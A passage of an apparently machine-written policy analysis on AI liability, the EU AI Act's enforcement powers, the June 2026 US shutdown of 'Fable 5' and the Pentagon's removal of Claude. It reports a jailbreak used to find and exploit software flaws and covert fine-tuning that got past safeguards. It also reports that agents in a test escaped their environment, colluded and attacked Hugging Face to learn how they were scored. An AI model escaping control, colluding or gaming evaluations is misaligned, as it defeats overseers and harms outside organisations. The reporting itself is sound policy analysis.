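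A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the system's original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Suppose the vendor of a recruiting tool replaces the tool's general-purpose model with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes noticeably. Whether the vendor needs a new assessment depends partly on whether the old one covered such updates. This gives vendors a reason to describe future updates broadly.

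Schnurr also describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterward. The maker of the risk system releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate. The alarm system may then perform worse, because its maker tested it with the old estimates. Neither company has necessarily made a substantial modification, yet patients may be less safe.

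When a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original supplier is no longer that system's provider but must help the customer. Under the July 2026 amendments, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A small lender that couldn't explain why its summaries had become harsher would find this useful.

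The supplier owes none of this help, however, if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Gebru and colleagues objected to a similar exemption during the negotiations over the Act. Under its draft guidance, the Commission will treat a supplier's system as high-risk if the supplier presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. A supplier can therefore avoid both the classification and the duty to help with one sentence in its terms, and the lender then has to find another supplier or break the contract.

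A separate paragraph of Article 25 has no such exemption. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that European Parliament officials provisionally agreed in March 2026 to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The amended paragraph expressly covers companies that supply an AI model.

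It is less clear who should sign when the customer buys access through a cloud company. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that this customer has a contract with the cloud company but may not have one with the model provider. Deciding who should sign is even harder when an AI agent uses an online search engine, because the search company may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system.

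### The one-third rule

A customer that fine-tunes a model might also become the provider of a new model. The European Commission treats the customer as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It takes the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

Suppose a provider trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, so the line is at 10^25. The bank fine-tunes the model on 200,000 old complaint letters of 500 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and this one uses 200 billion. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, which the Commission also gives, puts the fine-tuning at:

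6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^20 operations

This is about 1/80,000 of the threshold. To reach it, the bank would have to train the model on more than 8 trillion tokens, or the text of about 17 billion letters.

The bank probably doesn't know how much computing power the provider used. If it can't find out or estimate the amount, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. In this example, the substitute cutoff is a third of the usual one, but the bank is still almost 28,000 times below it.

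A business that fine-tunes a model through an API may also be less likely to count as the one who modified it, because the original provider keeps control of the parameters. The European Commission says that this control may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Those that do need to document only their own changes, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case they must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks.

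The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission plans to review them as technology changes. They do not appear to have changed so far. Mayer Brown gives dates in April and July 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but the Commission lists only the July 2025 version on its website, and the threshold Mayer Brown describes is the same as in that version.

The one-third rule is easy to apply, but the amount of computing power used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how it changed the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through its API so that it would act on harmful instructions. In another, fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened models' safeguards. The paper also cites research on cheap ways to improve a finished model, including fine-tuning, better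 prompts and access to tools. Most of these raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The Commission could still decide that a small modification had changed a model significantly, since the one-third threshold is only an indication. But a business well below the threshold can reasonably assume it has not become a model provider. It is unclear who must update the model's documentation in that case. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, concludes that the duty implicitly stays with the original provider, unless the business sells the modified model under its own name. Yet the Act doesn't require the business to tell the original provider what it changed.

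### Proposals for companies that modify models

Regulators could close this gap by imposing duties on everyone who modifies a model, but those duties would cover a great many people and companies. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Those who modify models range from individuals to multinationals, and a rule that suited a medical software company might make little sense for a student.

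Williams and colleagues would therefore start with voluntary guidance for both model providers and the companies that modify their models. Governments that regulate model providers should also require them to reduce the risks of later modifications, for example by restricting what customers can change. Governments should add direct duties only for modifiers that could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These companies might have to test their modified models for dangerous abilities and report incidents.

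This order seems sensible for hosted models. The provider fine-tunes the model on its own servers, so it can inspect the training data and test the result before the customer uses it. These checks can fail, since the covert fine-tuning of GPT-4 got past an inspection of the data. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that providers might also respond by forbidding useful modifications. For open-weight models, the provider can do much less, and direct duties on modifiers may be the only ones available. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

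Other researchers doubt that the law should rely so heavily on fixed roles. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh argued that several companies working together often produce these systems' outcomes, which makes it hard to hold any one of them accountable. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche make a related criticism of the EU's three roles, arguing that a single product may combine several models, some of them trained on the outputs of others, and that the Act barely considers the cloud platforms that distribute them.

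Meyers and colleagues would still give one company the main responsibility before a product goes on sale, to avoid duplicated work. After that, every company in the chain would have to share whatever information the others need to deal with a failure. The Act doesn't currently require a model's provider and the businesses that build on it to tell each other about serious incidents unless the model poses systemic risk. Amazon and Microsoft, which both resell other companies' models, supported the project. They might welcome less rigid roles, but probably not the suggestion that cloud platforms could be pivotal in monitoring risks.

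A duty to share information would help the hospital with the faulty alarms, whose suppliers might otherwise blame each other. But patients still wouldn't know which company to complain to. Teichmann bases the division of duties on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. For a fine-tuned model, some of these factors apply more to the bank, which chose the letters and benefits from the result, and others to the provider, which controls the parameters and is better able to test them. It would be simpler to make the bank answer to its customers and require the provider to help it, much as Article 25 does for some high-risk systems.

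### Contracts and small customers

In the meantime, companies mostly divide responsibility by contract. Orrick advises model providers to make customers report any fine-tuning, allow audits and supply documentation. It also suggests that customers pay for updating regulatory disclosures and reimburse the provider for any fine caused by the customer's breach. Williams and colleagues report that some providers already disclaim liability for modifications.

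The reporting terms are reasonable, because a provider can't document a change it doesn't know about. The promise to reimburse fines is more of a problem for small businesses, which usually have to accept a provider's standard terms. Suppose a start-up with €300,000 in the bank fine-tunes a model carelessly, and the Commission fines the provider €5 million for it. The start-up would go bankrupt, and the provider would still pay most of the fine. A large bank could afford the same promise, but it could probably negotiate better terms.

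Such terms can also put the cost of a failure on a company that has little control over its cause. A contract doesn't give a small company the power or access that Brown warned it might lack. A provider that can pass on the cost has less reason to prevent the failure.

The Act allows the AI Office to publish template contract terms for providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. A small lender could cite these terms in negotiations, but they would be voluntary and would not cover the bank's complaints assistant. The Commission's guidelines don't deal with liability, so whether an injured customer can sue the model provider depends on other laws.

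### Three faults in the bank's assistant

Suppose the bank is in the EU, and its assistant misinforms customers about the deadline for going to the ombudsman. If the cause is an out-of-date policy page, the bank is clearly responsible, because it supplied the page. The bank would still be responsible if it had bought the assistant from a software company but supplied the page itself.

Now suppose the policy page is correct, but the bank has fine-tuned the model on old letters in which staff often forgot to mention the deadline, and the assistant leaves it out too. The bank is responsible for this as well, because it chose the letters and should have tested the result. But the same fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to obey instructions hidden in a customer's email, although nothing in the letters would suggest it. The provider can more easily discover this, since it ran the training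 and knows how the original model behaved. The bank's supervisor can make the bank stop using the fine-tuned model, but the Act doesn't clearly require either company to look for the weakness.

The fault might instead come from a new version of the model that miscalculates dates. Only the provider can repair the model, but the bank still has to answer to its customers and its supervisor, because it let the assistant send replies that nobody had checked. The provider must keep its documentation up to date, and the bank can complain to the AI Office if the provider doesn't. But the Act sets no standard for calculating dates, and a wrong deadline falls far short of a systemic risk. The bank can have its own software calculate the deadline, or go back to the previous version if the provider still offers it. Any compensation depends on the bank's contract, which may be with a cloud company.

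If the new version also distorted the bank's decisions about who is creditworthy, the bank would have a stronger claim to help from its model supplier once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. As the provider of a high-risk system, the bank would need a written agreement with the supplier about information and technical access. But if the supplier's terms prohibited credit scoring, the bank would have been violating them from the start.

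## Whether a model in wide use can be restricted or withdrawn

If a new version of a model miscalculates deadlines, a bank can calculate them with its own software until the provider fixes the fault. Other faults are too dangerous to leave in place during a repair, so a provider or a government may want to restrict or withdraw the model, even though thousands of businesses have built products on it.

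### Corrections short of a shutdown

The provider of a hosted model has several options between doing nothing and switching the model off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out a plan for using them when a danger emerges after release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises the options: a provider can restrict particular users, limit how often customers use the model, remove an ability or feature, forbid a use, or shut the model down. It can also combine these measures.

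Blocking a hacker's own account doesn't affect other customers, but if the hacker is using a software company's product, closing that company's account would cut off thousands of innocent people.

Limiting how often someone can use a model mostly delays misuse. If a model writes a working attack in 5% of its attempts and the provider allows ten attempts a day, an attacker has about a 40% chance of success on the first day and about a 99% chance by the end of the tenth.

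Removing a feature can be more effective. If attackers were hiding instructions in emails, the provider could switch off the model's access to outside tools. The bank's assistant would still answer questions about fees, but it could no longer attach statements to its replies. A provider can forbid a use, such as credit scoring, by adding one sentence to its terms, but to enforce the ban it has to recognise credit scoring in the traffic.

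A shutdown is often the easiest correction to make in a hurry because, unlike most of these narrower corrections, it doesn't require the provider to distinguish one customer, request or use from another. It is also usually the most disruptive for customers. A provider that wants a better option in an emergency has to prepare, for example by keeping logs and deciding in advance what would trigger each measure.

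O'Brien and colleagues discuss why a company might hesitate to restrict or withdraw a model, including harm to its own business and difficulty coordinating with other companies. A provider that suspends its model when others do not may lose customers to a rival whose model has the same flaw.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government took a widely available model offline for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for vetted organisations. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter putting both models under export controls. Anthropic needed a licence to give access to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including its own foreign employees. Axios reports that the company faced financial penalties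 if it failed to comply.

Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed online.

Even with more time, Anthropic would have struggled to apply the order selectively. A provider may be able to tell which country a request comes from, but it can't tell whether an engineer working in Texas is French or American. It also doesn't know the nationality of bank clerks who use an assistant built on the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal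 controls for checking nationality. With such controls, a provider could comply with a similar order without cutting off everyone, but many businesses would have to record the citizenship of every person who used their software.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 to return to a group of US organisations, which *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Businesses that bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore access on those platforms as quickly as it could.

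### Whether a narrow jailbreak justified the shutdown

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to find software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the company's concerns to the White House.

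The government had some grounds for alarm. Fable 5 differed from the restricted Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and another company had got past them within days. Officials could not be sure that evening how much further the technique would go. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks. Officials also said they had tried persuasion before using export controls, which one described to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If the danger was real, avoiding attacks on hospitals or power companies was well worth a few weeks without a new model.

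Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed very little. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same night, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed were minor and already known. Anthropic later found that three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws that Amazon had reported. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

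Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. It believes no provider can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule requiring withdrawal over any narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

The evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose, but the government's testing centre also examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. But much of this testing happened after the order, and officials who had only Amazon's report could reasonably have wanted a short pause while somebody checked it.

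The form of the pause is harder to defend. The order was about foreign nationals, so if Anthropic had been able to apply it as written, it would not have affected American criminals, who are just as dangerous with a jailbreak. Attackers could also keep using GPT-5.5 to find the same flaws.

Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with one of the narrower corrections, training a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. A deadline for building that filter might have achieved as much as the shutdown. But Anthropic had reportedly refused requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and officials may have doubted that it would move quickly without an order.

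### No published standard and no appeal

The government and Anthropic had no agreed rule for settling the dispute. The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of its security concern, and no public document stated what kind of jailbreak would justify taking a model offline. Ten days earlier, the President's executive order on advanced AI had stated that it did not authorise mandatory licences for releasing models. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

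The Atlantic Council also thinks export controls were the wrong tool. They can apply to AI, but they usually target a defined end use, such as developing a weapon. This order covered an entire service for a whole class of people.

The government negotiated the terms for lifting the order in private too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organisations. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. Some of these commitments are sensible, but another developer in the same position could not tell from them what it would have to do to get its model back online.

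The Atlantic Council proposes that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model, including how severe a problem must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The department could restrict a model only after its AI testing centre made a written finding. For a model already in wide use, the government would have to find broad, ongoing harm and send the finding to Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

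The written finding would probably have made the most difference in June. The 30-day limit would not have mattered, because the government lifted the controls after 18 days. The Atlantic Council's standard of ongoing harm seems too strict. If someone found a jailbreak that reliably produced instructions for a biological weapon, a government should be able to act before anyone builds the weapon. Strong evidence that severe harm is likely should be enough, and a severity scale like the one Anthropic has drafted could help officials assess the risk.

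A notice period could be dangerous when the flaw is serious, since attackers would have until the deadline to exploit it. The law could let an order take effect immediately in those cases, then require the government to produce its evidence within a few days and give the provider a quick hearing. In less urgent cases, the hearing could come first.

None of these reforms would do much to protect customers in other countries. Just Security reports that allied governments were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems when the order cut them off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". President Trump seems to have had a similar worry. A week before the order, he instructed national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system on which US forces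 depend.

### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The Pentagon had meanwhile been trying to remove Claude from its own systems. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model approved for the US military's classified networks. They later fell out over how the military could use it. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

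On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed six months to phase it out, as WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day and made the designation formal in early March. The designation barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude after the six months.

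The software built around Claude was harder to change than the model itself. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on classified networks, who called it simple to take one model out and install another. But Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets, relied on instructions and automated tasks that people had built with Claude. One source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

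The replacement also needed security approval. A contractor interviewed for the Reuters report, which Air Force Times republished, expected recertification to take months, and the head of another contractor warned that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer estimated that just starting to move operations in Iran off Claude would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

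Many Claude users didn't want to give it up. Some staff delayed replacing it because they were still using it to automate their work. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to move slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle their dispute before the deadline. Other staff complied at once and went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

The Pentagon took about seven months to phase out Anthropic's products, missing its six-month deadline. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, officials confirmed to the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Sources told the BBC that the military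 had used Claude until then, including for operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*).

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the change had had no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight ones. Sankar has an interest in making the switch sound painless, because Palantir sells the software. Staff who went back to Excel would probably disagree with him, at least about the spring. Still, predictions that recertification alone would take more than a year seem to have been too pessimistic.

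### Why Fable 5 was easier to switch off

Anthropic removed Fable 5 in one evening, while the Pentagon needed seven months to remove an older model from its systems. The biggest difference was how long people had relied on each model. The Pentagon had spent more than a year connecting Claude to its data and training people to use it. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few businesses could have built anything important on it. Few individual users could have depended on it yet either, although Anthropic complained that the government was recalling a product used by "hundreds of millions of people".

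Fable 5's customers could also easily go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which was available through the same API and which many had been using the week before. At the Pentagon, by contrast, Claude had been the only large language model publicly known to run on classified networks. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI signed a deal to supply those networks, but its models still had to pass security reviews, and staff had to rebuild the tools they had made with Claude.

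A commercial bank would probably fall somewhere between these cases. If the government switched off a model that the bank's complaints assistant had used for two years, the bank could connect another one that evening. It might then need a few weeks to rerun old complaints through the new model, rewrite some of the instructions and check that the assistant still sent people in debt to a member of staff. A hospital that needed a regulator's approval to change models would take longer.

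The two orders also had different legal purposes. The Fable 5 order restricted what a company could offer to others, whereas in the Claude case the government was mainly acting as a customer changing supplier, and Anthropic could still sell the model to businesses that did not work for the military. The Pentagon case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is for a dependent organisation to stop using a model than of a regulator's power to take one off the market.

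The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the two courts that heard the dispute reached different results. On 27 August, a federal judge in California called one designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to punish Anthropic by cutting it off from unrelated business (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). By then most of the classified work had moved away from Claude, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would have come too late to keep Claude in place.

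The Fable 5 order leaves little doubt that a government can get a hosted model switched off, at least when the provider is within its reach, but it is much weaker evidence that a government can do this well. The order was meant for foreign nationals but affected everyone. The government lifted it after private negotiations, so its legal basis remains largely untested. The disruption was tolerable partly because the model was three days old. If officials had discovered the same jailbreak a year later, they could have had the model switched off just as quickly, but many more products would have stopped working.

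### Dependence as an obstacle to withdrawal

A regulator may be unwilling to withdraw a model that thousands of banks, hospitals and software companies rely on, because switching it off could hurt more people than the fault that prompted the withdrawal. The provider knows this too, so it is unlikely to take the threat of withdrawal seriously and has less reason to prevent faults. The problem is worst for the most widely used models, whose faults also affect the most people.

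Suppose 1,000 businesses use a model with a fault that costs each business and its customers a combined £1,000 a day, and the provider needs 30 days to repair it. Leaving the model online during that time would cost £30 million. Suppose also that if the model were withdrawn, each business would lose £10,000 a day for the 60 days it took to get a replacement working. Withdrawal would then cost £600 million, and a sensible regulator would leave the model online while the provider repaired it.

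The Pentagon's experience supports this argument up to a point. Its leaders had publicly called Anthropic a risk to national security, and they controlled the organisation that had to stop using Claude. Yet the military kept using it for seven months, including in combat operations. Officials probably didn't think the danger was urgent, since their dispute was over contract terms. If Claude had been leaking secrets, they would presumably have removed it sooner and accepted more disruption. But a bank supervisor can't command a bank's programmers as a defence secretary can command soldiers, and it would have to deal with many banks at once.

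The Pentagon moved away from the model despite depending on it. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whichever company made it. With several approved models on the network, staff can switch if one falls behind or if a court, a government or a provider cuts off access to it.

Withdrawing a model would cost less if businesses had a fallback. If each of the 1,000 businesses could switch in two days, a withdrawal would cost £20 million, less than leaving the fault in place for a month. The regulator could then credibly threaten withdrawal again. Financial firms in the EU already need a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function, and supervisors could ask them to name the substitute model and show that it works.

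To keep a fallback model ready, the bank would have to maintain a second set of instructions and test both models whenever its policies changed. Its staff would also have to learn what mistakes the fallback tends to make. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted by Scientific American, worried that people accustomed to Claude would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

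The choice of fallback matters too. A second model from the same provider is the easiest to connect and would have been enough for most customers in June, but it may share the fault, and it won't help if the whole company goes offline or loses its right to sell in that country. A rival's model avoids this problem, but the rival could run out of computing power if too many businesses switch to it at once. An open-weight model on the bank's own servers is the least exposed to other people's decisions, and one a few months behind the best hosted models is probably good enough to handle complaints about overdraft fees. But if that model proved dangerous, no provider could switch it off.

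Notice periods help businesses that have no fallback yet. An authority that can order a withdrawal, as the European Commission can, could immediately bar new customers and give existing ones three months to leave, or longer for hospitals. For a fault that causes slow, widespread harm, such as biased summaries of loan applications, this would be much better than waiting for a perfect repair. Substitutes may also improve during the notice period. In March, Pentagon staff told Reuters that Claude was better than the alternatives, but by September, according to Michael, Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT.

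When a fault is too dangerous to allow three months' notice, the businesses that depend most on the model have to be able to switch to another at once. A supervisor could find out which of them can switch by asking each to run on its fallback model for one ordinary working day a year. The results would also give a realistic estimate of how much notice the rest would need.

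## Whether regulators can compel providers to comply

A bank with a tested fallback can cope with losing its model, but someone still has to make the provider withdraw or repair the model. In June the US government did so with export controls, without publishing a standard. The EU set out its procedure in advance. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to question providers of general-purpose models, test the models, request changes or complete withdrawal, and fine providers that refuse. Its AI Office does most of this work.

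### From questions to a withdrawal

The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, in the Commission's consolidated text, it can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires providers to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider has complied. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may write the reply, but the provider remains responsible for it.

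If the answers don't settle the matter, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, 60 outside experts who advise the Office.

Ordinary API access would not be enough for some of these tests, because it shows only how a model behaves with its filters switched on. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), therefore allow it to demand the model's parameters, access to the servers that host the model, and a way to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have.

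The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and train its model to answer them, or work out which weakness the Commission suspected. The model might still detect the test without its provider's help.

Article 93 lets the Commission respond to a bad result by requesting that a provider meet its documentation and copyright duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. The article doesn't set this condition for withdrawal, requiring only that any measure be necessary and appropriate. This is odd, because withdrawal is the harshest measure on the list, and a court would probably expect evidence for it that is at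 least as strong.

A provider can sometimes avoid all this by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk. If it does so during what the Act calls a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the commitments legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, in which companies often settle a case by agreeing to change their behaviour, without any finding that they broke the law. If a provider breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the case.

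### How far a fine goes

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

The same maximum fine applies whether a provider breaks the Act's substantive rules, ignores a requested measure, blocks an evaluation or fails to answer a request for information. Article 101 contains no lower tier, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access. A lower maximum would give a provider with something to hide a reason to refuse the documents and accept the smaller fine.

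Article 93 plainly provides for restricting models from the European market. Some lawyers nevertheless think the AI Office can effectively only issue fines, and Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that it cannot restrict models. Scannell is wrong about the law, but his complaint has some merit in practice, because the Commission cannot shut off a model itself. If a provider refuses to withdraw a model, the Commission can fine it and perhaps go to court, while customers keep sending requests to the model.

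Whether a fine is enough to make a provider comply depends on how quickly the Commission imposes it. Suppose a provider has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine is €600 million, and it earns €30 million a week in profit from a model the Commission wants off the market. After 20 weeks of refusing to withdraw the model, its profit from it equals the maximum fine. If the Commission takes a year to impose the fine, the provider keeps almost €1 billion after paying it.

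A real provider would have to consider that the Commission might fine it again if it kept refusing, and that European banks would hesitate to build on a model whose provider was defying their regulator. The law could also make refusal less attractive by setting a daily penalty. Article 101 mentions "periodic" payments in its instructions for choosing an amount, but doesn't specify how large they can be.

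Fining a provider is also slow, partly for good reasons. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings, and give it at least 21 days to submit a response of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider can't easily escape a fine by waiting, since the Commission has five years to act and each new request restarts that period, up to ten years in total plus any time spent in court.

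In an emergency, the procedural rules allow the Commission to order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety and the evidence so far points to an infringement. This power is the EU's nearest equivalent to the American order of June, with the advantage that the grounds for using it are public.

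No provider has yet challenged the Commission's power to order interim measures, but one probably would. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that lawmakers did not grant. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying such an order as a ground for a fine, although the Commission might treat disobedience as a breach of the Act in itself.

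### The first four months

The AI Office prefers to talk to providers before giving them orders. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls regular technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussion isn't enough. Before August, the AI Office had little alternative to discussion. According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed in June to give the EU access to Mythos only after months of requests.

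The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received one. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their heavier duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, adds that the requests were not as simple as their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

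Many of the questions concerned security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission wanted evidence of safeguards against model theft by people or other AI systems. The Commission also asked what access providers give external evaluators and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations. Other questions covered copyright and how providers monitor the use of their models after release. The answers on monitoring could give the AI Office information about business customers that providers have stopped publishing.

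Two sets of incidents in the summer had made these questions urgent. In July, AI agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

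The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The office wanted more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU.

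On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

The Commission has shown that it can get documents from companies that had not volunteered enough, but not yet that it can make one of them change a model.

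### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The first cases may depend on whether the Act applies at all. It exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so the company could reasonably argue that the Act did not cover them.

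However, the exemption does not cover testing in the real world, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world. OpenAI could reply that it never chose to run a test there, and that an accident during laboratory testing does not make it real-world testing.

The Commission told MLex that using a model internally, as both companies did in their tests, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would look at each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. He thought lawmakers would have to amend the Act if the exemption did cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argued that nobody could read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent operating outside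 its controlled environment.

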